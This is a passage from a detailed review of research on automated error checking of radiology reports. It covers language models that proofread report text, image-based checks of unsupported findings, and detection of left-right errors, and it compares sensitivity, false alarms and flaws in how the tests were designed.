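| Diagnostic contradiction | "Stable" cancer changed to "progressive" | 79% | 67% |
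| Inappropriate recommendation | Urgent CT after a normal chest examination | 78% | 66% |

GPT-4.1's results for impossible statements ranged from 33.7% in MRI reports to 47.9% in X-ray reports. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues attribute this to language models learning which words tend to go together, so that "metal calcifications" reads smoothly even though a radiologist would see at once that it makes no sense. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested two models with one basic prompt, and the researchers say the results do not show the best the models could do.

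Their test also contained no error-free reports, so it could not measure specificity. A checker that flagged every report would have detected 100% of the errors. No radiologists took the test for comparison.

Zhou and colleagues used real mistakes by radiologists. They collected 4,480 reports that their hospital in Wenzhou, China, had recorded as modified. They then excluded revised misdiagnoses, disputed cases, and all cases where verifying the error would require looking at the images again, which left 1,363 reports. These exclusions make sense for a test of text checking, but they removed more than two thirds of the modified reports, including those with the kinds of error that matter most in an AI draft.

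The main test set had 1,431 errors in 1,263 reports, most of them on CT scans. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, found 89% of the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 85%, GPT-4o 76% and GPT-4 65%. DeepSeek-R1 did best on wrong locations (96%) and worst on added words or phrases (81%).

Two choices probably raised these figures. The researchers refined their prompt on 100 reports from the test set. They also used language models, including DeepSeek-R1, to look for errors that the first human annotator had missed. A senior radiologist could reject the models' suggestions, but errors that DeepSeek-R1 detected were still more likely to enter the reference standard than errors it missed.

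On a separate set of 100 faulty and 100 correct reports, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of 120 errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct reports. Junior radiologists found 80% of the errors and senior radiologists 78%, differences small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 found 10 of the 19 errors that involved added words or phrases, while the best radiologists found 17.

The Kunming study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to everyday conditions because it used reports from three months of ordinary work at one hospital, rather than reports already known to be faulty. It covered 95,582 reports and excluded emergency examinations. A junior radiologist had drafted each report and a senior one had reviewed it, so most of the remaining mistakes had presumably got past two people. Two expert annotators found at least one error that showed in the text alone in 4.6% of the reports.

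Qwen3 had a sensitivity of 0.99, a specificity of 0.99 and a positive predictive value of 0.90. It recognised every error in the "other" category, such as wrong units. It performed worst on contradictions between findings and impression, recognising 93% of them. About a quarter of the cases it labelled as contradictions were other kinds of error or not errors.

Qwen3's balanced accuracy was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second. This measure averages the detection rates for each category so that the many correct reports do not dominate. The same two experts set the reference standard at both hospitals, so the second result tests the model on new reports but not against other experts' judgments.

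Wang and colleagues also gave 300 of the faulty reports to three radiologists. Qwen3 put 96% of the errors in the right category, while the radiologists, who had ten, six and three years' experience, managed 67%, 53% and 45%. The radiologists noticed more errors than these figures show, because an error they spotted but miscategorised counted as a miss. The radiologists also worked without the images, which they would normally have.

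The researchers compared Qwen3 with GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 10,000 randomly chosen reports and picked it over these newer models for its accuracy of 0.96. That accuracy is weaker evidence for the choice than it seems, because a checker that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.95 if about 4.6% of those reports contained errors.

The Kunming categories cover only text-internal errors, so the sensitivity of 0.99 says nothing about findings missing from the whole report.

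### Why detection rates run from a third to nearly all

Results can be very different on ordinary reports. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 check 1,000 unaltered American reports. With a single prompt, it flagged 191 reports, and reviewers found a real error in only 12 of them. Another version first reduced each report to its findings and impression, and later re-examined each suspected error. It found 14 real errors with 74 false alarms, which raised the positive predictive value from 0.06 to 0.16, still far below the 0.90 at Kunming.

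| Study | Checker | Errors | Errors detected | Correct reports wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salam and colleagues | GPT-4o | 397 inserted | 88% | 0 of 20 |
| Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 1,024 inserted | 66.5% | Not tested |
| Warr and colleagues | Llama 3.3, best prompt | 8,500 inserted | 85% | 14% |
| Zhou and colleagues, separate set | DeepSeek-R1 | 120 real | 83% | 3% |
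| Wang and colleagues, first hospital | Qwen3 | 4,431 reports with real errors | 99% of reports | About 1% |
| Kim and colleagues | o3, single prompt | Unknown number, real | Unknown | About 18% |

**Inserted and real errors.** When researchers insert errors, they know exactly what they changed, but these errors can be easier to find than real ones. GPT-4 caught about 83% of the inserted errors in both early tests but only 65% of the real errors in Wenzhou. DeepSeek-R1 found 94% of the errors that Zhou and colleagues inserted into English reports, compared with 83% of the real errors in their separate Chinese set. The language also differed, but DeepSeek-R1 was trained mainly on Chinese text, so this should, if anything, have made the real errors easier for it to find.

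A checker trained on inserted errors can also learn patterns specific to how they were inserted. Warr and colleagues wrote a program that changed the conclusions of Oxford PET/CT reports, for example by swapping "mild" for "severe", and trained small language models to detect the changes. One with only 15 million parameters found 95% of the inserted errors and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct reports, better than any large model they prompted without further training. When they left certain word pairs out of the training, detection of errors involving those words fell by 1.5 to 26 percentage points. The test reports also included seven real errors that doctors had later corrected. The best small model and Llama 3.3 each found four, and neither detected a missing "no".

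Inserted errors aren't always easy to detect, though. Llama 3.3 found only a quarter of the impossible statements that Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues inserted into MRI reports.

A checker's overall detection rate is an average over all the errors in a test, so it will be higher on a test full of typing and unit mistakes than on one full of contradictions. GPT-4o found 95% of the numerical errors in the Bonn test and 76% of the discrepancies between findings and impression. Qwen3 also did better on wrong units than on contradictions.

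Models detected errors better when the prompt told them what to check. Li and colleagues tested seven models on 1,170 real errors from a Beijing hospital's quality records, first with a plain request to list any errors and then with their six checks. With the checks, the average F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.85. It rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for discrepancies between findings and impression, and from 0.57 to 0.75 for interpretation errors, such as advising observation for a large lung mass. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from 0.88 to 0.90, while the radiology-specific checks raised it to 0.93. Llama 3.3 found 88% of the Beijing errors with these checks, compared with only 54% in the study by Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, which used different reports and errors.

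Researchers disagree about what the impression has to contain. Li and colleagues give an example of an error in which a liver cyst appears in the findings but not in the impression. Sun and colleagues, however, had GPT-4 write error-free reports and told it to leave minor abnormalities out of the impression. A checker that flags the missing cyst would be right by Li's standard but probably wrong by Sun's.

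This may partly explain the gap between the Kunming results and those of Kim and colleagues, whose reviewers accepted many statements that only looked contradictory. In one report, o3 flagged a liver described as having "normal morphology" because it also contained numerous lesions. A radiologist would understand that the liver's overall shape was normal. In another, o3 flagged a contradiction because the report described no masses in the pelvis but metastases in the pelvic bones. The rarity of errors in those 1,000 reports also lowered the positive predictive value.

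**Newer models found more errors.** With the same prompt and the same Wenzhou reports, GPT-4o found 11 percentage points more errors than GPT-4, and DeepSeek-R1 found 13 points more than GPT-4o. The version of GPT-4.1 that detected a third of the impossible statements in MRI reports dates from April 2025, and newer models may well do better. A newer model with the wrong prompt can still raise many false alarms, as o3 did.

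### From proofreading to checking AI drafts

The Radiological Society of North America announced the 2024 experiment under the headline *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). That was a fair description for proofreading, except that senior radiologists still did better than the model. Later models have matched or beaten radiologists in larger tests with real errors. These results do not establish that such a model could also check AI drafts.

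The first problem is that human-written and AI-generated reports contain different errors. Dictation software can transcribe "pleural effusion" as "chloral effusion", and tired people mistype or skip words. An AI generator does not transcribe speech, and its training on finished reports makes misspellings unlikely. None of these studies measured how often AI drafts contain misspellings or contradictions, so the share of AI errors that a proofreader could catch is unknown. Some drafts, such as MAIRA-X's, have no impression section, so they cannot contain contradictions between the findings and the impression.

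The second problem is that a draft can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose the impression of the invented draft read "small right pneumothorax, enlarged heart" instead of "no pneumothorax". Without the contradiction, a text checker would have no clear basis for flagging the draft. But the draft would still put the pneumothorax on the wrong side, describe a normal heart as enlarged, and omit the nodule. A generator that bases its impression on its own findings tends to produce this kind of report, because any mistake in the findings carries over into the impression.

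High sensitivity for text-internal errors does not help a checker catch errors that don't show in the text. If, for illustration, 20 of every 100 faulty drafts had a text-internal error, a checker with Qwen3's sensitivity would flag all or nearly all of those 20, but it would miss the other 80 except for any it flagged by accident.

Even a good score on errors that are meant to require the image can be misleading. In an early version of their test, Cheng and colleagues inserted errors into the text of reports, and a model that received only the report scored well. The altered text evidently contained clues to the errors. A generator's mistake may leave no such clue, because the rest of the draft may have been written to agree with it.

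The comparison with radiologists is also narrower than the headline suggests. The radiologists at Kunming had only the text, as the model did. A radiologist who reviews an AI draft has the images open and can notice that the heart is of normal size. In RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, Yifan Peng, one of the researchers behind the fine-tuned Llama model, describes the more modest role of "a smart proofreader sitting beside the radiologist".

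Text checking can still catch some mistakes that are typical of generators. ReXErr lists repeated and contradictory sentences among the errors associated with AI drafts. A checker could catch the CT model's reports of hysterectomies in patients with a prostate if the draft also mentioned the prostate or gave the patient's sex. It can also flag the word "unchanged" if its input shows that there was no earlier scan. Some of these errors resemble the impossible statements that GPT-4.1 mostly missed, so the high scores for typing and unit mistakes are a poor guide to how well a checker would catch such errors.

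The proofreading results apply more directly once a radiologist has edited the draft. A radiologist who corrects "right" to "left" in the findings but not in the impression, or who dictates a new sentence that contradicts an old one, makes the same kind of mistake as the radiologists in Wenzhou and Kunming. A text check just before signing could catch it, whether a person or an AI wrote the first version.

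## Unsupported findings: errors that show only against the image

The "enlarged heart" in the invented draft is an image-dependent error. A checker can't detect it from the wording alone and has to compare the statement with the X-ray.

Heart size is hard to judge. Even AIRead, the best generator in the Seoul comparison, often mislabeled normal hearts as enlarged. Radiologists can be unsure too. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a report in which the radiologist calls the heart enlarged but adds that the patient had turned to the left, which could account for part of the apparent enlargement.

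Researchers have tried two broad ways to check a stated finding. One is to get new evidence from the image by questioning a vision-language model, locating the finding or running an image classifier. The other is to look for signs of uncertainty in the generator, either in repeated drafts or in its internal activity.

### Asking a vision-language model

The most direct method splits the draft into single statements and asks a vision-language model whether the X-ray supports each one. For the invented draft, one question would be "Is there evidence of an enlarged heart in this image?", and an answer of "no" would flag the statement.

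Wang and Li included questions of this kind in HalluCXR. Six models each answered one yes-or-no question about each of 856 X-rays. According to labels drawn from the original reports, the correct answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so a model that always answered "yes" would have been 79% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on present and absent findings, would have been only 50%. On that measure, GPT-5.1 scored 74.2%, Gemini 3 Flash 52.7% and LLaVA-NeXT 50.0%.

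Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT did badly because they tended to answer yes whatever the X-ray showed. As checkers, they would approve most unsupported findings. Qwen2-VL tended to answer no. It rejected 89% of the absent findings but recognised only 21% of those present, so it would flag most of the correct findings in a draft.

GPT-5.1's result is also less impressive than it looks, because it had almost no advantage over BiomedCLIP, which scored 74.1%. BiomedCLIP is a much simpler model that measures how well an image matches each label on a fixed list and can't write a sentence.

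The three findings that the models in HalluCXR invented most often were an enlarged heart, lung opacity and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A vision-language model used as a checker may therefore be prone to the same errors it is supposed to catch. Asking the model for a confidence level does not solve this. Qwen2-VL gave 100% confidence for 89% of its answers, and about three quarters of those answers contained a hallucination.

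### Locating the finding

Phrase grounding means finding the part of an image that a phrase describes. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, combine it with a verdict on whether the finding is real:

1. Software reduces each sentence of the draft to a standard label, such as "edema, present, right lung", so that differences in writing style matter less.
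2. The checker receives the label and the X-ray. It returns a rectangle marking where the finding should be and a verdict, real or fake.
3. A program compares that rectangle with the location the draft implies.

To train the checker, the team took real findings from annotated X-rays and made false versions of them. They reversed a finding ("edema" became "no edema"), changed its location, or replaced it with one the patient did not have. This produced over 27 million examples.

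The verdicts were right 90% to 94% of the time on four collections of X-rays. The rectangles had an average overlap of 0.49 to 0.57 with the correct ones, where overlap is the area two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. An overlap of 0.5 means two rectangles of equal size share two thirds of their area. MAIRA-2, a generator that can also mark where its findings are, scored 0.39 to 0.51.

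The paper does not compare its checker's accuracy with that of simply labeling every finding false, a comparison it needs because false findings far outnumbered real ones in the data. One collection, MS-CXR, had 24,338 false findings and 2,247 real ones. If the test portion had the same mix, labeling every finding false would have been right about 92% of the time, and the trained checker scored 94%. On VinDr-CXR, where the mix was less lopsided, the same method would have scored about 73%, well below the trained checker's 90%. The checker had evidently learned something, but the headline accuracy overstates how much.

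Mahmood's team also ran the checker on drafts from seven generators and calculated each generator's average error score twice, once from the checker's output and once from the annotated truth. The two sets of scores had a concordance of 0.997, where 1 would mean identical scores. Averages can agree even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because a false alarm on one X-ray offsets a missed error on another. The result supports using the checker to compare generators, but a radiologist who wants to know whether a particular patient's heart is enlarged needs the individual verdict, which is less reliable.

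Location also helps little with the enlarged heart, since the correct rectangle surrounds the heart whatever its size. It should help more with a nodule, which occupies one small spot. The checker does not look for findings that the draft leaves out. Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues (2024) described an earlier version in *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports*. When they used it to correct AI drafts, the drafts' quality improved by over 40% on their own measure.

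### Regenerating the report

RadFlag needs no image model of its own. It relies on the assumption that a generator will repeat a finding consistently if the image supports it and less consistently if it is a guess. The method uses the generator's temperature, a setting that controls how readily it picks a less likely next word:

1. The generator writes the draft at a low temperature.
2. It writes ten more reports from the same X-ray at a higher temperature.
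3. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the draft.
4. RadFlag flags the sentence if the count falls below a threshold.

The threshold for the generator MedVersa was six. A sentence describing an enlarged heart would pass if eight of the ten extra reports also described one, but RadFlag would flag it if only three did. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold using 300 reports, aiming to flag no more than 5% of correct sentences.

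RadFlag flagged 201 sentences in 208 MedVersa drafts, and 147 of them were unsupported, a positive predictive value of 73%. It missed another 375 unsupported sentences, so its sensitivity was only 28%. For a second generator, RaDialog, the positive predictive value was 71% and the sensitivity was 24%.

RadFlag can also sort whole drafts by their number of flags. The 57 drafts with at least two flags averaged 4.2 unsupported sentences, compared with 1.9 in the other 151. A radiologist could use the flag count to decide which drafts to read most carefully or discard, but drafts with fewer than two flags would still contain nearly two unsupported sentences on average.

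The method fails when the generator makes the same mistake consistently. A generator that has learned to call hearts enlarged will do so in most of the ten extra reports, and RadFlag will count the repetition as support. The results by subject fit this explanation. RadFlag was right in 54 of 63 flags on sentences about tubes and other devices, 34 of 48 on the heart and the centre of the chest, and 9 of 16 on the pleura, the lining around the lungs. RadFlag also counts an extra report as support if it gives a different severity or location, so it misses much of the disagreement about details.

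These drafts came from real generators and contained the generators' own mistakes, so the evidence is more relevant to AI drafting than most, but the reference standard is weaker. GPT-4 decided whether each sentence was unsupported by comparing it with the radiologist's report, and it agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences. GPT-4 also did the counting in step 3, so the same misreading could cause a sentence to be flagged and then cause that flag to be scored as correct.

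### Reading the generator's internal activity

Before a generator produces each word fragment, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that determine what comes next. These may carry signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the text. In *ReXTrust*, Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to detect these signs in MedVersa. For each finding in a draft, the network takes 4,096 numbers per word fragment from one of MedVersa's middle layers and returns a risk score from 0 to 1. In one draft, "small right apical pneumothorax" scored 0.89, and the radiologist's report did not support it.

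ReXTrust was trained on 1,923 imaging studies, in which GPT-4o had labelled each finding by comparing the draft with the radiologist's report. On 424 studies from other patients, it reached an AUROC of 0.875. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported finding gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing gives 0.5. RadFlag scored 0.800 on the same drafts, and combining the two methods gave 0.882.

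ReXTrust's F1 varied by type of finding, even among the findings where it gave its most decisive scores: 0.91 for pneumonia, 0.84 for pleural effusion, 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes. The low score for pneumothorax is a particular concern because pneumothorax was the most common subject of critical errors in MAIRA-X's drafts.

A hospital could use such a checker only if the generator's vendor gave it access to the generator's hidden states. It would also need a new checker for each generator, and enough radiologists' reports to train each one.

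How ReXTrust reaches its scores is less clear. Hidden states reflect both the image and the words, and some phrases are more likely than others to be wrong. ReXTrust may have partly learned which of MedVersa's phrases tend to be wrong, regardless of what the X-ray shows. Hardy and colleagues compared ReXTrust with several other detectors, but none of them scored a finding from its wording alone, so the comparison cannot show how much ReXTrust relies on the image rather than the wording.

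Some newer generators have a built-in checker. After CogRad drafts a chest X-ray report, its verifier scores each sentence against the image, and if any scores below 0.5, the system rewrites the whole report, at most twice. *CogRad* (Khan, Maqsood and colleagues, 2026) still reports that about 44% of the findings and devices named in the system's reports were absent from the radiologists' versions. This may be partly because training pushed the verifier to give high scores to text from real reports but included no false sentences, so it had little opportunity to learn what an unsupported sentence looks like. Before rewriting, the system also raises its suspicion scores for every region of the image, which might help it find a missed nodule but seems unlikely to help it remove an invented one.

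### Comparing the report with a classifier's scores

RAD-LINTER, which Cheng and colleagues released in November 2026, uses two models. An image classifier scores the X-ray for each of nine conditions, including an enlarged heart, effusion, pneumothorax and nodule. A language model then takes the report and the scores as input, but not the image. The team fine-tuned this small model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,816 examples.

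A score of 0.6 or more counts as high and a score of 0.2 or less as low. RAD-LINTER looks for three kinds of disagreement:

- The report states a finding that has a low score.
- The report denies or never mentions a finding that has a high score.
- The report hedges about a finding that has a high score.

If the invented patient's normal heart scored 0.1, "enlarged heart" would be a disagreement and RAD-LINTER should flag it. If the heart scored 0.4, RAD-LINTER would not flag the statement, because scores between the two limits never count as a disagreement.

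In Cheng and colleagues' early test, which used inserted errors, a model that saw only the report reached an F1 score of 0.905. A high score would therefore not have shown that RAD-LINTER compared the report with anything else, so they replaced the test.

The new test leaves the reports unaltered and changes the scores that accompany them. It uses groups of four pairs, made from two real reports and two real sets of scores from other patients. In a group about heart size, the correct answers would be:

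| Report | High score for enlarged heart | Low score for enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| "Heart size is normal" | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| "The heart is enlarged" | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The other eight scores agree with both reports in every pair. A checker that reads only the report must give the same answer across each row, and one that reads only the scores must give the same answer down each column. Either checker gets exactly two of the four pairs right, so its accuracy is 50% and it never gets a whole group right.

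RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of pairs correctly on 131 such groups, compared with 80.5% for a program that searched for keywords and nearby words such as "no" or "possible". It got all four pairs right in 94.4% of groups, against 56.5% for the keyword program. For stated findings with low scores, the category that includes unsupported findings, the two scored 98.0% and 77.1%. Without fine-tuning, the same language model scored 52.7% overall. It flagged most of the inconsistent pairs but nearly as many of the consistent ones.

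The design still allowed a cruder shortcut, because a report that mentions no abnormality is probably inconsistent with a high score for any finding. A simple program that used such broad clues reached 94% on the groups where they helped most and 56% on the others. RAD-LINTER scored above 98% on both, so it had learned to match individual findings with their scores.

All these figures measure agreement with the classifier. If the classifier gives a normal heart a high score and the report correctly calls it normal, the test treats flagging that statement as the correct result. No radiologist checked whether the statements were true of the patients, and the test could not have shown this because it paired reports with other patients' scores.

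RAD-LINTER outperformed the simple keyword rules by learning to imitate a different, more elaborate set. That set, combined with the score limits, produced the correct answers, so the two together would have scored 100% if used as a checker.

Other choices probably helped too. The classifier's own training data included the test X-rays. Three quarters of the groups concerned an enlarged heart or atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), and none concerned pneumothorax. The team also revised its training method after the first version scored only 51% to 59% on the test. On 181 groups with less strictly selected reports, accuracy was 93.4%, still well above the keyword program's 75.3%.

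### Tests that a checker can pass without the image

The problem that Cheng and colleagues found could affect any test built on inserted errors, and researchers have built several for vision-language models. For *Exploring Multimodal Large Language Models for Radiology Report Error-checking*, Wu, Kim and colleagues (2023) inserted, removed and substituted content in reports on X-rays and CT scans. Their fine-tuned models did about as well as clinicians at deciding whether a report contained an error, but struggled to name its type. For *MedErr-CT*, Kyung, Park and colleagues (2025) turned the task into questions about CT scans and reports. They tested models that take in whole three-dimensional scans, which did much better on some kinds of error than on others. Zou and colleagues tested nine vision-language models on CorBenchX.

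A model that is given the image may not use it. Someone who changes "mild" to "severe" to create a test error may leave "no treatment needed" in another sentence, and a model can detect the contradiction without looking at the scan. A fair test therefore needs a control in which the model receives only the text. If it does nearly as well, the test mostly measures how well the model finds errors from the text alone.

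Text can also contain clues to errors that were not deliberately inserted. In HalluCXR, answer length alone predicted whether an answer contained a hallucination, with an AUROC of up to 0.908. That is higher than ReXTrust's score, although the two tests used different material. Longer answers make more claims that could be wrong, and HalluCXR mixed short yes-or-no answers with long descriptions. Length can be a useful warning sign, but a radiologist cannot use it to identify which statement is false.

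### Judging real corrections to CT reports

Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, avoided most of the inserted errors by using revisions that radiologists had actually made. At a Seattle hospital's emergency department, trainees write preliminary reports on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, and senior radiologists later revise them. The researchers took 50 examinations and turned the differences between the two versions into short proposed edits. A model receives the scan, the preliminary report and one edit. It has to decide three things:

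- whether the edit is right, partly right or wrong, given the scan;
- whether the problem it addresses is critical, moderate or negligible;
- whether it corrects, adds or clarifies something.

Most of the edits add something to the report, so judging them means checking a stated finding against a scan. The real edits came from senior radiologists, so almost all of them were right. To balance the test, the team had GPT-5.2 write plausible but false edits, which a radiologist confirmed were wrong. The final test set had 274 edits, 126 of them wrong.

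The models received 10, 20 or 50 slices of the scan, or a video of all the slices. The table gives each model's range of scores across these four settings. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer, calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5-plus | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the edit right? (mixed set) | 46–53% | 65–69% | 56–63% | 48% |
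| How serious is the problem? (mixed set) | 46–53% | 54–56% | 52–54% | 51% |
| What kind of edit is it? (mixed set) | 81% | 78–82% | 82–84% | 70% |
| All three correct (mixed set) | 17–25% | 31–34% | 22–30% | Not calculable |
| Is the edit right? (real edits only) | 68–80% | 58–66% | 42–51% | 86% |
| How serious is the problem? (real edits only) | 41–56% | 61–65% | 57–63% | 76% |

The models did best at identifying the type of edit, which they could largely work out from the text. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-plus judged whether the edit was right clearly better than a program that always gave the same answer, and even the best result was wrong in about three in ten cases. The models' severity ratings were hardly better than calling everything negligible. On the real edits alone, a program that approved every edit would have beaten all three models, because they rejected or downgraded many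 sound corrections by senior radiologists.

More slices did not reliably improve accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the first question fell from 52% with 10 slices to 46% with 50. Either the extra slices did not contain the relevant finding or the model made little use of them. The published results do not include a run without images, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

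RADAR is limited as evidence about AI drafts because people wrote the preliminary reports, one radiologist supplied the reference answers, and the false edits are a kind of inserted error. The real edits still model everyday checking better than swapped words do, because each one reflects something a trainee missed or described badly.

### How far image checking lags behind, and why

The yes-or-no questions in HalluCXR are the closest counterpart to the text checks in the previous section. GPT-5.1's balanced accuracy on these questions was 74%, while Qwen3 had a sensitivity and specificity of 99% for text-internal errors in the Kunming reports. The materials differ so much that the 25-percentage-point gap is only a rough guide. RadFlag's 28% sensitivity on AI drafts suggests that a checker set to avoid false alarms can miss most unsupported statements.

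Weak image reading is probably the main cause. When RAD-LINTER received the image evidence as nine numbers, a very small language model could compare it with the report almost perfectly, by the test's own rules. Getting trustworthy evidence from the image is therefore harder than comparing it with the report. Fan and colleagues' experiment with RG-MVR supports this, since the system's drafts improved greatly once it received correct findings.

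ReXTrust's evaluation gives a more direct hint that RAD-LINTER's 98.5% may not carry over to real drafts. One of the rival detectors, UniHD, checked MedVersa's statements with separate image models from the same software library as RAD-LINTER's classifier, and its AUROC was only 0.657. However, Hardy and colleagues had adapted UniHD from a general-purpose tool and acknowledge that they may have underestimated it.

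The size of the gap is uncertain because test design can bias the results in either direction. Clues in altered text and unbalanced sets of answers make checkers look better than they are. Incomplete reference reports can make them look worse, because a checker loses a point for approving a true finding that the radiologist left out.

The age of the models also matters. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 12 to 22 percentage points in judging whether RADAR's mixed edits were right, a larger effect than that of any change in the number of slices. The newest general-purpose models in these experiments date from no later than May 2026, and the MedVersa drafts date from 2024. Current models may therefore read images considerably better than these scores suggest.

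Cheng and colleagues propose a next step that would address several of these problems. A checker would compare each report with the patient's own image, and radiologists would judge whether its flags pointed to real errors. To apply this test to AI drafting, the reports would have to be unaltered drafts from a current generator, and radiologists would also have to read a sample of the unflagged drafts to find errors the checker missed.

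## Left-right errors

A laterality error can be a single wrong word in an otherwise sound report, but it can lead a clinician to place a drain in or operate on the healthy side of the body. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) lists possible consequences that include removing a patient's only working kidney, amputating the wrong limb and removing a healthy testicle. Surgeons class wrong-side surgery as a "never event", one that should not happen.

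### How often reports give the wrong side

Estimates of left-right errors depend heavily on how researchers look for them. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists infrequently misidentify body side of lesion*, a study led by J. Sangwaiya took all 1,065,322 radiology reports from 2007 in one database and searched those with an addendum (a note added after signing) for the words "left" and "right". The researchers found few side errors, but this method can find only mistakes that somebody noticed and corrected. In Medical Xpress' *Side discrepancy errors in radiology reports rare but often clinically significant* (2009), Sangwaiya says that most published counts of medical errors are probably too low, perhaps by a factor of 20 or more.

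Weng and colleagues found a much higher rate when a radiologist read every report in their sample. Of 10,000 X-ray reports from three branches of Chi Mei hospital in Taiwan, 120 (1.2%) had a clear left-right error. They included only examinations whose order named a side, such as "left knee", so the rate does not apply to all imaging.

Mixing up left and right is a common mistake in human drafts. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* examined proofreading changes to residents' preliminary reports at one hospital. "Right" and "left" were among the four words changed most often, regardless of specialty, type of scan, or whether the report followed a structured template.

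Left-right errors can also arise before anyone writes the radiology report, when an order or an image label gives the wrong side. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority received 652 reports of radiology mix-ups in 2009, and 15% of them involved the wrong side. The others involved the wrong patient, test or body part.

There is little evidence on left-right errors in AI drafts. A radiologist who read 100 of RadVLM's chest X-ray reports for Alzughaibi's study noticed that some put a finding on the wrong side, but gave no count.

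### What the text can and cannot show

A wrong side can come to light in three ways, and each needs different evidence:

- **Self-contradiction:** the findings describe a fracture of the left wrist and the impression a fracture of the right. The report alone is enough to show that something is wrong.
- **Mismatch with the order:** the doctor ordered an X-ray of the left knee and the report describes a fracture of the right tibia. A checker needs the order or the examination label as well.
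- **Mismatch with the image:** the report gives the same wrong side throughout, and the order names no side. Only the image can expose the error.

The invented draft reports the patient's left pneumothorax on the right, which does not match the image. The left chest tube mentioned in the text hints at the error, because doctors insert a chest tube on the side that needs draining. But the tube might be there for an earlier pneumothorax or for fluid on the left, and the right lung might have collapsed since.

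More text could strengthen the hint. If the order read "follow-up of left pneumothorax", that would justify a prompt for the radiologist to look again. The checker would still lack proof of an error, and it could not determine whether the report should say that the pneumothorax was on the left or that the tube was on the right. If the patient had no tube, there would not even be a hint.

### Checking the report against the order

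The simplest checkers search for "left" and "right" and compare them across the report or with the imaging order. Weng and colleagues describe an earlier system that compared reports with the hospital's examination data and flagged mismatches for immediate correction. Another tool only highlighted "left" and "right" so that radiologists would recheck them before signing.

Keyword rules raise many false alarms, because a correct report can mention both sides. For *Assessing Laterality Errors in Radiology* (2024), a radiologist reviewed 898 reports that a commercial tool, mPower, had flagged for mismatched sides. Only 324 (36%) contained a real error.

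The task is harder when one report covers several examinations, as 70% of the Chi Mei reports did. Suppose a doctor orders X-rays of the chest and the left shoulder. "Right clavicle fracture" is then acceptable in the paragraph about the chest, which shows both collarbones, but wrong in the paragraph about the left shoulder. Left-right errors were also more common in these combined reports, at 1.47% versus 0.57% in single-examination reports.

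Weng and colleagues built a checker that divides the work between a language model and a conventional program:

1. GPT-4o extracts each body part and its side from the report and puts them into standard terms. For example, "Rt genu valgum" (knock knee) becomes "right knee".
2. The program looks up which structures each ordered examination can show. A knee X-ray can show the femur and tibia, and a chest X-ray the ribs and collarbones.
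3. If a structure's side does not fit the order or the paragraph heading, the program flags the report.

The team developed the rules on reports from two branches and tested them on 1,804 reports from the third, 18 of which had left-right errors. A second, artificial test used 889 correct reports and 889 copies in which a radiologist had reversed one left-right term. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

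| Checker | Real errors found, of 18 | False alarms in 1,786 correct reports | Inserted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 10 | 2 | 88% |
| Rules adjusted to individual radiologists' habits | 14 | 2 | 90% |
| Rules with GPT-4o | 16 | 7 | 93% |
| GPT-4o alone | 16 | 57 | 95% |
| ClinicalBERT, a small model trained on inserted errors | 12 | About 240 | 75% |

GPT-4o alone looked like the best checker in the artificial test, where 98% of its flags were right, but on the real reports only 22% were right. It wrongly flagged about 2% of the correct reports in the artificial test and 3% of the correct real ones, so most of the drop came from errors being rarer in the real reports. ClinicalBERT's false-alarm rate rose much more, from about 1% to 14%, which suggests that training on reversed words had not prepared it for how radiologists write.

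Many of GPT-4o's 59 wrong answers were failures of reasoning. In 28 it treated a legitimate style of reporting as an error, and in 9 its reasoning was inconsistent, for instance finding no side error but flagging the report anyway. Using it only to standardise the wording avoided most of these failures. Five of the combined checker's seven false alarms came from reports that mentioned the opposite side for comparison.

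Judging by these results, mismatches with the order look close to solved, at least for X-rays of limbs and joints, but the test included only 18 real errors. One radiologist labelled nearly all the reports and counted ambiguous ones as correct, because settling them would have required the images. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their checker cannot catch a left rib fracture reported as a right one on a chest X-ray.

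### When the report contradicts itself

Recent language models are good at detecting self-contradictions in ordinary reports. In the Kunming study by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 detected at least 93% of the errors in every category, including laterality confusion.

Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues got much weaker results with inserted errors and a basic prompt. Their wrong-location category covers more than side swaps. GPT-4.1 detected 81.7% of these errors in CT reports, 79.2% in X-ray reports and 49.0% in MRI reports. Llama 3.3 detected 67.3%, 60.4% and 33.7%, respectively.

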